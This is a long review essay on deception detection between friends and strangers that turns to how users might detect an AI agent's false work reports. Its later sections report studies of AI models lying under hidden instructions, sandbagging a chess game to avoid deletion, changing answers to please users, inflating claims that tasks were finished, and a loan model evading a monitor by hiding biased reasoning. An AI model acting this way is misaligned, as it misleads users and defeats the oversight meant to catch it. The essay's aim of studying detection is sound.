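Close friends' accuracy at detecting deception rose from 56% to 66%, while less close friends did not improve. Each judge saw eight expressions by their friend in a session, so the rise is less than one more correct answer per person. The p-value was .09, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if nothing had really changed. Most psychologists would not count that as a finding on its own. Close friends also got better at guessing the friend's true emotion, from 57% to 72%, and the evidence for that improvement was stronger, with a p-value of .024.

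The paper's main result is that the advantage of judging a friend over a stranger grew among close friends, from 6 points to 28. More than half of that growth came from the judges getting worse with strangers, where their accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected by chance. Nobody had predicted this. Morris and colleagues suggest that judges who expected to do well with their friend may have tried less hard with the stranger, but they did not measure effort or confidence and say the result needs repeating.

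Another oddity is that the less close friends began as the better judges, at 64%. Some of the apparent improvement in one group and decline in the other may just be two small groups moving back towards a common average. At six months the close friends scored 66% and the less close friends 60%, a small difference for groups of 25 and 20 judges. The analysis also had seven factors, which give 127 possible effects, so a few will look striking by chance. In the result's favour, Morris and colleagues had predicted that only close friends would improve, because Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield had already found this with a different task.

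### Whether the judge or the friend had changed

The judges scored 56% on the one-month recordings both at first and five months later, but 66% on new recordings made when the friendship was six months old. If the extra five months had made the judges better at reading their friends, their score on the old recordings should have risen too. The same people judged the old and new recordings on the same day, so the difference must come from the senders.

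It seems unlikely that the judges remembered their first answers and repeated them, since five months had passed and they saw the expressions in a different order the second time.

Morris and colleagues aren't sure what the senders did differently. Judges rated them as less expressive in the second session, so perhaps they had stopped exaggerating and returned to more natural expressions, which made a faked one look awkward by comparison. The senders probably weren't signalling on purpose, because close friends did just as well when the sender was trying to convey the expression to a stranger.

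Senders can deliberately signal to people who know them well. In a 1990 experiment by Fleming and colleagues, people recorded a video message about which of four songs to choose. The same video had to lead their friends to the right song and strangers to the wrong one. Most senders included false personal details that only a friend would notice, and a few used facial expressions that their friends would recognise. Their friends understood these signals. This shows how much two people can share that an outsider misses, although the senders were helping their friends rather than deceiving them.

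Researchers have also found that the sender matters among strangers. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) point out in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* that in Bond and DePaulo's work, accuracy depended more on who was lying than on who was judging. Few people are good at judging whether someone is lying, though some people are easy to read.

The judges may still have learned something about their friends, despite their results on the old recordings. If the senders had simply become easier to read, strangers should have read them better too, but judges did not improve with strangers. A close friend must therefore have brought something to the new recordings that a stranger lacked. Judges may have learned how their friend behaves now, which would help little with recordings made when the two were still being polite to each other. If so, the skill applies only to that friend and becomes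 less useful as the friend changes.

### Exposure or closeness

In both studies, only close friends improved. The less close friends were in the same course and had known each other for the same six months, so they should have improved too if exposure is what matters. This result counts against both the baseline argument and the claim that closeness makes people worse at detecting deception.

DePaulo and Kashy's diary study, *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships*, also links closeness to the discovery of lies. For a week, 77 students and 70 other adults recorded their social interactions and their lies. According to Morris and colleagues, the liars were more likely to report that a lie had been discovered if they felt close to the person they had told it to. How long the two had known each other and how often they met made no difference. But the diaries don't show that close friends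 are better at noticing lies, because a lie can also be discovered when the liar confesses or a mutual friend mentions the truth, and both seem more likely between people who are close.

Closeness may have helped in the two laboratory studies because close friends see more of each other's lives and so know each other better. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, close friends talked about an average of 10.6 of 18 listed topics, such as family conflict and personal crises, while less close friends talked about 7.4. Someone who has watched a friend talk about a family row has seen a wider range of that friend's behavior than someone who has discussed only films and grades.

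Women may benefit more than men from knowing someone well. Vrij reports that women are no better than men at detecting strangers' lies. But in one study he describes, they were better at detecting their romantic partner's lies, and in another, pairs of female friends improved over six months while pairs of male friends did not. He suggests that women may be more aware of how their friends and partners behave when honest, or may notice smaller departures from that behavior.

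None of these judges faced a lie that mattered. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, the senders made faces at film clips because an experimenter asked them to, and neither friend stood to lose anything. Even with so little at stake, the friends' advantage in reading emotion disappeared when the sender was faking. A real lie between friends would often give the judge more reason to ignore the signs, so the 61% probably overstates how well people would detect a serious lie by a friend.

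### Knowing the situation

A judge can also know the situation a statement is about without knowing the speaker. Someone who has worked in a restaurant kitchen will notice if a stranger's story about a dinner shift has the dishes going out in the wrong order.

In all four experiments in *Listening, Not Watching* (Reinhard, Sporer and colleagues, 2011), people who were familiar with the situation were better at recognising both truths and lies. They seem to have done better because they paid more attention to what the speaker said and less to how the speaker looked. Improving on both truths and lies is a gain in sensitivity, which is rare in this field.

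In a follow-up, *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability*, Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach (2013) changed only what participants believed about their own knowledge. They led some to think that they were familiar with the situation and others to think that they weren't. The first group was 21% more accurate, again partly because they relied more on content. They were also more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, unlike that of people judging acquaintances in Cash and colleagues' experiment. So some of the benefit of knowing a situation comes from listening to what is said, which people could presumably do without knowing the situation. Vrij also found that police officers watching real interviews with suspects did better if they looked for vague or contradictory answers than if they looked for fidgeting and averted eyes.

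A study of written deception directly compared knowing the person with knowing the situation. In the game Mafia, one player secretly plays the mafia, and the others discuss who it might be and vote somebody out each round. Researchers analysed 1,242 games played by groups of six to eight people in chat rooms on a Chinese gaming website. They measured how often the other players had met the mafia player in earlier games and how much experience those players had at detecting the mafia.

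Groups with more experience of detecting caught the mafia player more often, although they took longer to agree on a suspect. Having played with that person before made no significant difference. The website assigned roles at random and each game had only one mafia player, so most of those earlier games would have shown the person playing honestly, which is the kind of exposure needed to learn a baseline. This is not a strong test, because players mostly joined games at random and may seldom have met the same person often enough to learn much. The benefit of experience was also tiny, since experience, acquaintance with the mafia player and the spread of detecting skill within the group together explained less than 1% of the variation in whether groups succeeded.

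Experience at detecting lies doesn't always help. Vrij reports that most studies find no link between a police officer's years of service and accuracy, though longer-serving officers do judge more people to be lying. Feedback may explain why experience helps in some settings and not others. Players of the game Mafia soon learn who was lying, whereas a detective may never find out whether someone she believed was telling the truth.

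### What long use of an AI model could teach

The programmer who has worked with one model for a year has certainly seen enough to learn its baseline, if it has a stable one. But if the experiments with short recordings are a guide, her new colleague could learn much of that baseline from a handful of checked reports. Ten of those may teach her colleague more than she has learned from the several hundred she has read and never tested. Her advantage would come from the false reports she has caught. If she has traced several of them back to what the agent did, she may know how this model writes when it has skipped a step, which a newcomer won't know.

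In the friendship experiment, judges were no better at reading the old recordings after five more months. Most of the improvement between close friends came from a change in the sender, who became easier for that friend to read. There is no obvious reason why a model should change in the same way for a programmer who has used it for a year. It doesn't behave carefully at first and then become less careful as she keeps using it. Without such a change, the experiment gives no grounds for expecting her accuracy to rise, though her confidence could easily rise anyway.

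Knowing the work is different from knowing the model. If a user knows that the full set of tests takes twenty minutes to run, and the agent reports after five minutes that all of them passed, she has good reason to doubt it, even if she has never used that model before.

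## The case that lies are caught by evidence, whoever is looking

Levine thinks people catch most lies by comparing claims with facts. For example, a user who knows that the tests take twenty minutes can doubt an AI's report that they passed after five. He thinks friends, spouses and strangers all do badly when they judge by a person's manner, because manner is a poor guide to honesty. If he is right, who reads the report matters less than whether they have something to check it against.

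### Believing by default

In *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that people believe each other by default, because they could hardly learn from each other or work together if they had to assess every piece of information that reached them. This default goes further than truth bias, which appears when somebody asks people to judge whether a statement is honest. Most of the time nobody asks, and the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to the listener at all.

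According to truth-default theory, people are usually right to believe others, because most people tell the truth unless the truth gets in the way of something they want, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. After his 1990 experiment with McCornack, Levine attributed truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers it useful, and chose the word "default" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

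DePaulo and Kashy's diary study supports him on how often people lie, and to whom. For every 100 conversations, the students told about 28 lies to best friends, 48 to acquaintances and 77 to strangers. The older adults told 17, 33 and 56. The figures for strangers are probably too high, because participants recorded conversations of under ten minutes only if they had lied in them. DePaulo and Kashy conclude that trusting friends more than strangers isn't a mistake, even though it looks like one in laboratory tests with equal numbers of truths and lies.

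One exception was mothers. Students felt very close to them but told them 46 lies per 100 conversations. DePaulo and Kashy suggest this is because mothers still control money and privileges, and students care what their mothers think of them. That would fit Levine's view that people lie when they have a reason to.

In Levine's theory, a listener believes a speaker unless something triggers suspicion. She may notice that the speaker has a motive to lie, or that the story contradicts itself or something she already knows. A third party may warn her. The speaker may also look shifty, but Levine thinks such behaviour rarely settles whether someone lied. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener starts to examine what she heard, possibly long afterwards.

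*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) compares Levine's account with a rival one by the psychologist Chris Street, who thinks that people who lack specific information make a sensible guess based on how honest others generally are. The two accounts usually lead to the same prediction, but they could differ for a user who has read that AI agents often overstate their work. Street's account predicts that she will discount every report a little, while Levine's suggests that she may read tomorrow's report without considering that it might be overstated.

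### What to listen for

In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) separates four things that researchers often treat as one. Cues are specific behaviours that an observer can count, such as pauses or details in a story. Demeanour is the overall impression they create, for instance of confidence or friendliness. Content is the meaning of what someone says, and context is what a listener needs to know to understand it.

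Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanour. Some people seem honest when they lie, and others seem dishonest when they tell the truth, so observers make the same mistakes about the same people. Levine himself has no visual memory, so he can't honestly describe something he saw in visual detail, and a judge who counted details might take him for a liar. A judge who attended to content would instead check the details he did give against the known facts.

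Some researchers, including ten Brinke and colleagues, think people detect lies better unconsciously than when they deliberate. In 2020 the psychologist Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported that distrustful participants did worse than chance, partly because they consciously relied on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine objected that uninformative cues can't push accuracy far below chance, and that intuition will seem to help or hurt depending on whether the few speakers in an experiment happen to look as honest as they are. Stel and van Dijk (2021) replied in *Response* that liars move their hands less, so relying on the false belief that they move them more could lower accuracy.

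### How people found out about real lies

In 2002 Park, Levine, McCornack and two colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. According to *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023), third parties had exposed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and unsolicited confessions 8%, and some students described a combination of methods. Only 2.4% of students had relied on the liar's words or behaviour alone, or 11.3% including those who combined behaviour with something else.

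The students caught 14.9% of the lies when they heard them. For 60.3% of the lies, the discovery came more than a day later, and for 39.7%, more than a week later. The standard experiment doesn't let participants use the methods that led to most of these discoveries. Even when a listener catches a lie immediately, the liar's behaviour may not have given it away, because the listener may already know that the claim is false.

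Most of the liars in Park's study were friends, partners or relatives of the people who caught them. Those people presumably knew well how the liars normally behaved, but they seldom said that this was how they had discovered the lie.

Because old lies are difficult to recall and people may tidy up the story, Sánchez and colleagues asked 25 Spanish students to fill in a form over ten weeks whenever they felt they had detected a lie told to them face to face. In 41 of the 67 cases reported (61%), the student had suspected nothing until the lie came to light. About 83% of the clues that revealed these lies had nothing to do with behaviour. Physical or other tangible evidence was the most common, followed by a contradiction with something the student knew. In the paper's invented example, a woman tells her boyfriend that she has to study all weekend, and he later sees a photograph of her at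 a party that Saturday night.

When the students did suspect a lie, about a third of the methods they used to check involved watching or provoking behaviour, but these were seldom the ones that worked. Students named a most useful method for 19 lies. It was a way of getting outside information in 14 cases and relied on behaviour in four.

People don't seem to learn from experience that lies are caught by evidence. In a 2015 study, Masip and Herrero asked participants how lies can be detected, and most answers were about behaviour. They then asked how the participants had actually detected a lie in the past, and most answers were about other kinds of information.

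### What context adds

Blair, Levine and Shaw tested in 2010 whether background information helps people detect lies. According to Sánchez and colleagues, judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also had relevant background information were right 75%. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) quotes Blair and colleagues as saying that in all but one of the studies they changed only the contextual information. In those studies, the speakers' behaviour was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

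If the judges favoured neither answer, the rise from 57% to 75% corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 0.35 to 1.35. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, friends who had known each other for up to six months reached about 0.56. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but researchers have found no effect of friendship nearly as large as the effect of a relevant fact.

The information that helps catch a lie can be ordinary. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) describes Levine's example of a police interview, where it helps to know the basic facts of the alleged crime and whether the young man in the room is a suspect, a witness or a victim. Levine also cites a 2001 study in which students judged interviews with close to chance accuracy, but were right 69% of the time when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

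In a 2013 experiment, Charles Bond and others compared what judges could do with behaviour, with knowledge of the speaker's incentives, and with both.

| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker's visible behaviour | 51% |
| Behaviour and the speaker's incentive to lie or tell the truth | 76% |
| The incentive alone | 97% |

Judges did much worse when they could also see the speaker, apparently because the speaker's manner led them to disregard information that was nearly all they needed. An accuracy of 97% is possible only if speakers nearly always did what their incentives favoured, which is far from true in ordinary life. The experiment therefore overstates how much one can infer from motive, but it shows that watching someone can make judgments less accurate when better information is available.

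These experiments share a weakness. The researchers chose background information they expected to be useful, while a person outside the laboratory has to work out which facts matter. Swann and colleagues' students also had more information after hearing a woman chat about her background, but it had no bearing on whether she had HIV.

### Why closeness predicted discovery

If lies are discovered through evidence, they should be discovered more often between people who meet often or have known each other for years. DePaulo and Kashy expected this, reasoning that frequent contact gives people chances to find out and long acquaintance gives them knowledge to check a story against. They also expected closeness to help. After keeping diaries for a week, participants marked whether each lie had been discovered.

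Only closeness had the predicted effect, with lies to people closer to the liar more likely to have come out. This was clear among the students and in the two groups combined, but not among the older adults alone. The length of the relationship made no reliable difference. Contrary to the prediction, lies to people the liar saw more often were less likely to have come out, especially among the older adults.

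DePaulo and Kashy suggest that opportunity and knowledge may do little to expose a lie unless the other person cares about knowing the truth. A colleague who hears a doubtful story about someone's weekend may be able to check it but have no interest in doing so, whereas a close friend asks how the trip went and notices when the answer doesn't fit. This is a guess made after the results were in, but it is compatible with Levine's theory, because evidence exposes a lie only if someone connects it with what the liar said.

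The students also thought that people close to them were less likely to have believed the lie when they heard it. This could be because close friends read behaviour well, or equally because they already knew the facts. One student told an acquaintance that his father was an ambassador, which would not have worked on a close friend who knew his father was a bartender.

Sánchez and colleagues found that discoveries depended on how easily the two people could interact, not on emotional closeness, which seems to contradict the diary study. But they counted discovered lies without knowing how many lies each liar had told. A flatmate may account for more discovered lies than an uncle simply because he has more chances to lie. In the diary study, DePaulo and Kashy recorded both failed and successful lies, so their study is the better guide to what gets a lie discovered.

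But their record came from the liars, who may not have known that somebody had seen through them, and it stopped soon after the week ended. In Park's study, about 40% of the discovered lies took longer than a week to come out, so the diaries probably missed many late discoveries, which are the ones long acquaintance might have helped with.

### Lies that nobody discovers

When a researcher asks people about lies they have discovered, they will leave out the times they correctly sensed that a friend was lying but never got proof. In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2017) showed how much the question matters by asking some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one.

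| How they knew | Lies they discovered | Lies they suspected |
|---|---|---|
| The liar's behaviour | 1.3% | 43.4% |
| Physical evidence | 37.3% | 19.3% |
| A third party | 36.0% | 7.2% |
| A clash with what they already knew | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| A confession | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| A combination | 4.0% | 10.8% |

Novotny and colleagues argue that people often first suspect a lie because of someone's behaviour, then confirm it with evidence. For example, a man who is usually relaxed blushes when a friend asks why he missed her party. She mentions it to someone else, who saw him at a different party. The behavioural baseline is therefore useful for telling when to look for evidence. But the study can't show how often such suspicions were right, and people may remember a blush only after they learn about the lie.

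Undiscovered lies are a more serious problem for Levine's account. Sánchez and colleagues' students discovered about one lie every four weeks. Surveys suggest that people tell one or two lies a day on average, and every lie has a listener, so an average person would hear roughly 70 to 140 in ten weeks. The students reported about two each. The comparison is rough because a few people tell most lies and the students counted only lies told face to face. Even so, evidence may account for most of the lies people catch while the great majority go uncaught.

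People who look for information aren't always safer, either. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud. Among the 958 who had nearly become victims, 69% said they had recognised the fraud, and only 7.8% had looked for more information. People who relied on what they already knew about fraud were less likely to become victims, while those who looked for information were more likely to. Searching probably didn't cause the harm, since someone who recognises a scam has no need to look it up, and someone who phones the bank may already be half convinced.

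Levine's theory also leaves room for familiarity, despite his criticism of cues. He counts a speaker's background and idiosyncrasies as part of the context. Levine sometimes transposes things because he is dyslexic, and a listener who knows this will not take a transposed number for a lie. Friends and spouses also have far better access to evidence. They see the bank statement, meet the colleagues and remember last month's version of the story. If they catch more lies for these reasons, a stranger with the same facts should do about as well.

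### Evidence about an AI agent's work

An AI agent's work often leaves better evidence than a conversation does. The agent's log lists the commands it ran, the files show what it changed, and anyone can run the tests again. If a chatbot cites a source, the reader can open it. Most of this evidence is available immediately, whereas Park's students usually had to wait for a friend to let something slip. It is also available to newcomers, so the programmer's new colleague can search the log for a test run as well as she can.

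Levine advises interviewers to investigate before they interview, to ask questions whose answers they can check, and then to check them. For an AI agent, this might mean reading the log before the agent's summary, since a confident summary could distract a reviewer from the facts, much as the speakers distracted the judges in Bond's experiment. It also means treating the style of a report as demeanour rather than evidence, since a long list of checks may look thorough even if none of them tested what the user cares about.

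A newcomer still needs to know what the job requires. In the case where the agent pushed its work to the wrong repository, a reviewer who didn't know where the work belonged could have read the whole log and found nothing wrong. Some claims come with little evidence to check, such as a chatbot's account of why it gave a piece of advice. An agent that writes its own tests also produces part of the evidence used to judge its work.

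The larger difficulty is that someone has to look for the evidence. Lies between people often come out by accident, through a photograph or a mutual friend. An agent's false work report may too, but possibly only when a customer finds that the software doesn't work. A user who believes the agent by default won't open the log unless something makes her suspicious, and few of the usual reasons for suspicion are present. The agent has no obvious motive to lie, and nobody who knows it is likely to warn her.

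So the strength of the case for evidence depends partly on how users behave, and the three positions lead to different expectations about AI on four questions:

1. Does deception by an AI system leave signs that a long-time user can learn? The case for familiarity needs it to. If there are no such signs, a year of experience with the model adds little to what a newcomer can find in the log.
2. Do people check an AI system less the longer they use it? If so, the most experienced users may miss evidence that is open to everyone.
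3. Does emotional attachment to an AI system make people less suspicious of it? Closeness between people gives them reasons not to notice a lie, but the diary study suggests that it can also make them care more about the truth.
4. Do the developer's own staff notice when a model deceives them? They often have long experience of a model as well as access to its records, so they should do well if either familiarity or evidence is enough.

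## Whether an AI's deception leaves signs that a long-time user can learn

A person can learn to spot lies only if lies look different from truths, the difference lasts long enough to be useful, and she finds out which statements were lies. Friendships usually meet these conditions to some degree, since people change slowly and some of their lies come out. A year of using an AI model may meet them much less.

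### Recognising AI writing

Heavy users learn something about how language models write. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to read non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Four of them did not use language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five often used models for writing and editing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 4% of the human ones.

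These figures give a d′ of about 0.1 for the first four readers and 3.2 for the heavy users, compared with an average of 0.24 for people judging strangers' lies. The majority verdict of the five heavy users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. Nobody had trained them for the task or told them which of their answers were right.

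But recognising AI writing is a different skill from recognising an AI's lies. The programmer's model writes both its true and its false reports, so they all have the marks of AI writing, and she can't use those marks to decide which to believe. Russell and colleagues did not study whether the articles were accurate.

The heavy users had probably also seen thousands of texts and known whether ChatGPT or a person wrote each one. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows where they came from, and knows that people wrote most of what she read before 2022. Nobody gets this kind of feedback about lies, because nothing in the drafts marks the false sentences.

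### Signs in deceptive answers

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, looked for signs of deception itself. Visitors to an Italian science festival asked two chatbots up to four questions each about an invented crime, then chose which one to shut off. Both chatbots ran on the same model, but hidden instructions made one of them the culprit and allowed it to lie. Players picked the culprit in 56.6% of 415 completed games.

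The culprit wrote differently from the innocent chatbot. It answered with a question three times as often, hedged in 30% of its answers rather than 17%, and wrote slightly less. A simple statistical formula based on such features picked the culprit in 75.6% of games. Choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

Picking a liar from a pair is easier than judging one speaker alone, because the judge can compare the two. Adjusted for this, the players' score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.23, almost exactly the average for people judging strangers, and the formula's score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98.

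Many players concentrated on the facts of the case, and those who asked about specific details did no better than those who didn't. The players had no log or witness to check a story against, so the chatbots' manner may have been the best information available. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against Levine's advice to ignore a speaker's manner.

The formula also had an advantage over the players because the researchers had fitted it to hundreds of games in which they knew the culprit. Players learned the answer after each game and could play again, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone improved. They tested the formula only on the same model and the same three stories, so it may reflect how one model plays a guilty chatbot, which could be quite different from how an agent writes when it has skipped a test.

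Signs of deception may also be fainter in models than in people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared games of Mafia played by language models with games played by people, and used another model to guess from the transcripts who the mafia were. It guessed better than chance in both cases but did worse on the models' games. The models were wordier than the people, though, and the longer transcripts may have made the guessing harder.

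### Detectors that learned one kind of lie

A user might learn a general sign of lying, or only the signs of particular lies she has seen before. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a language model learns when trained to detect lies. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

To collect examples of lies, the researchers asked models questions neutrally to get their normal answers, then asked again under some kind of pressure and looked for contradictions. In one setting, a model playing a family's publicist denied a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked directly. In another, a model played chess badly after reading that its developers would delete it if its rating rose too high, which is a kind of deliberate underperformance that researchers call sandbagging. Other models changed correct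 answers to agree with a user. Twelve settings produced about 200,000 labelled examples.

The researchers then trained versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5. The players in *RogueAI*, who also had to pick a liar from a pair, would score 0.566.

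The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. It levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, even with further training, which was barely better than asking the same model without special training. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't solve the problem either.

Detectors did work across settings that looked alike. One trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures with text characters also did well on the chess games, where the model again pretended to lack an ability. But detectors trained on factual lies did not do well on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly learned what each situation looked like, rather than features that lies share.

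Some larger models did much better with no training. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it about the transcripts. So the transcripts often contained enough information for a capable reader to detect the lie. Some of that information may have been easy to use, since in one group of scenarios the lying model's instructions openly told it to lie.

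People can learn from far fewer examples than neural networks need, but a programmer also sees far fewer lies. Most of the detectors' improvement came within the first 400 examples, half of which were lies. If she has read 600 reports in a year, and just under 2% of them falsely claimed that work was complete, the rate Anthropic found in everyday use, she has received about 11 such reports. Yang and colleagues' much higher figure of 37% would give her more than 200 reports with something false in them, but it includes honest mistakes.

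She may also learn only narrow lessons from those reports. Knowing how the model writes when it has skipped a test may not help her notice an invented citation. This matters less if she keeps getting the same kind of false report, because the trained detectors were very good at catching kinds they had already seen. Long use could therefore make her good at catching the model's usual false reports but no better than a newcomer at catching unusual ones.

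### Signs that change or disappear

In the friendship experiment by Morris and colleagues, close friends became easier for each other to read over five months, but an AI model's habits can change overnight when its developer releases a new version. Someone moving to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 from an earlier model would have had to become less wary of false claims that a task was finished and more wary of falsehoods the model was instructed to state.

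OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, while Russell and colleagues were still running their experiments, so they could test how well experienced readers detected a new model's writing. They added articles by its most capable version, o1-pro. For a final batch, they asked the five heavy users to list the signs they looked for, then told o1-pro to avoid those signs. The table compares the share of AI articles that one of these readers caught with the share caught by a majority vote of all five.

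| Source of the AI articles | One reader | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known signs | 0% | 100% |

That reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Because nobody told the readers which answers were wrong, this reader could not find out that the method had stopped working.

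The other four readers did well, and between them they still caught every article by a model that had a list of their methods. So signs of AI authorship can survive a change of model, and readers who look for several signs are less likely to be fooled than those who rely on one. It is less clear that signs of lying are as durable, because the marks of AI writing run through a whole article, while a false claim may take up a single sentence.

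The same model might also write as a cautious code reviewer in one product and a cheerful sales assistant in another, depending on the instructions a company gives it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested how role-play affects probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. The researchers had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and in 15 roles, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and checked whether eight existing probes could still pick out the false answers.

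Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same role. Some had learned to detect things that usually accompany honesty, such as obeying instructions. In one test, the instructions asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The wrong answer followed this format, while the correct one came in round brackets. All eight probes failed at least one test of this kind.

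The researchers also built a simple probe that passed all three of these tests, so role-play may not defeat every detector. But they designed its training examples to separate truth from obedience, while a user has to learn from whatever reports her work produces. If a model is polite and thorough when it does a job properly, she may come to trust politeness and thoroughness.

Training can also remove a sign without removing the behaviour behind it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that earlier researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy made the decision from the summary. The researchers deliberately designed the training to reward favouring some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model stopped mentioning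 nationality and instead described applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, so the second copy still turned them down.

The setup was artificial, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was planning to fool anyone. The result is still a warning to users who rely on one revealing phrase. If developers notice the same phrase and train against it, later versions may stop using it even if they still make false reports. The best-known signs are the most likely to disappear this way.

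### Finding out which statements were false

Even if an AI's deception leaves plain and lasting signs, a user can't learn them unless she knows which reports were deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often can't establish this either. They mean strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one would have to change what the owner seems to believe and see whether the dog behaves differently.

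A language model that lies after being told to act as a dishonest employee may be trying to deceive, or it may be following instructions about a fictional character. A prompt may also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one could still be honest. Hopkins and colleagues ran into these problems when they labelled their examples. About 25% of the first labels changed after a second model, with full information about each case, reviewed them. A human annotator and that model then gave the same label to all ten cases of flattering agreement they compared, but to only six of ten from the games.

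The programmer can check her model's report against the log without knowing whether the model had a plan. But a user who asks a chatbot for advice about her career or marriage may never find out whether it told her what it had reason to think was true.

Honest mistakes make signs of deception harder to learn. Suppose a model hedges in 60% of its deceptive reports and in 20% of all others, including those with honest mistakes. If half of the false reports a user catches are mistakes, she will see hedging in only 40% of them. The difference she has to notice shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

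The false reports a user never catches are a bigger problem, because she counts them as honest. They are also unlikely to resemble the ones she does catch. She can learn from a false report if the program crashes immediately, but she may not discover for months that a well-written report about a rarely used feature was false. She could become an expert on the model's clumsiest falsehoods and believe, with some reason, that she always catches them.

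Feedback helps people learn to tell AI text from human text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages and asked which one a person had written. Those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better at judging how far to trust themselves after about 20 pairs. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. This study also tested authorship rather than deception, but it suggests that people can quickly learn to spot signs in text once they are told the answers.

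No experiment from 2026 appears to have done the same for lies by having people judge an AI system's statements over repeated rounds and telling them each time whether they were right. The closest is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or right half the time, and the fifth tested how much people still relied on it.

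| | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, with feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Persuaded, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, talking to an assistant taught people nothing useful about whether to trust it. They relied on one that had misled them four times in a row about as much as on one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% was not reliable). When they got feedback, they quickly learned whether to trust the assistant.

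Participants learned how much to trust the assistant in general, which is a change in threshold. Improved sensitivity would have meant getting better at telling its true claims from its false ones, and there was little sign that they could. The assistant was more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if people were already very confident in their own answer, which looks more like knowing the subject than reading the assistant. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times could then persuade people of something false, even though they had received feedback throughout.

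Five conversations are far fewer than a user would have in a year of work, and the participants decided whether to take advice but did not say whether they thought the assistant was lying. A user who checks hundreds of reports may learn finer distinctions, but this experiment gives no evidence that she could learn them without checking.

### Simulations of long interactions

Researchers have studied longer relationships with AI agents by simulating them with models in every role. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consulting project for a start-up, with 14 linked tasks. One model did the work, another supervised it and kept a running score of its trust in the worker, and a third read the record afterwards to look for deception.

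Sudden problems, such as missing data or an impatient investor, gave the worker reasons to make things up. Eleven models played the worker, and the auditor flagged 21% of interactions as deceptive for the most honest model and 79% for the least honest. The supervisor also ended up trusting the more deceptive models less.

This could mean that the supervisor learned to recognise deception, but the comparison is between different workers and doesn't show the supervisor improving from one task to the next. It may instead have trusted workers less when their work was poor. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told a worker to cite its documents properly. The worker replied that it had "internalized" the requirement and went on citing them wrongly. The supervisor could see this fault without knowing how that model behaves when it lies.

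The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive interactions when it could read the history up to each step than when it judged each step alone. Some of the extra cases were omissions that came several turns after the events that prompted them. Someone who has followed a project from the start might also notice these, but so might a newcomer who reads the whole record.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied how much a customer, played by a model, trusted a company's AI agent. The company owed the customer something, such as a refund, but the agent had a business reason to refuse. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the agent knew what the customer was owed, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. The customer could look up the company's policy at any time.

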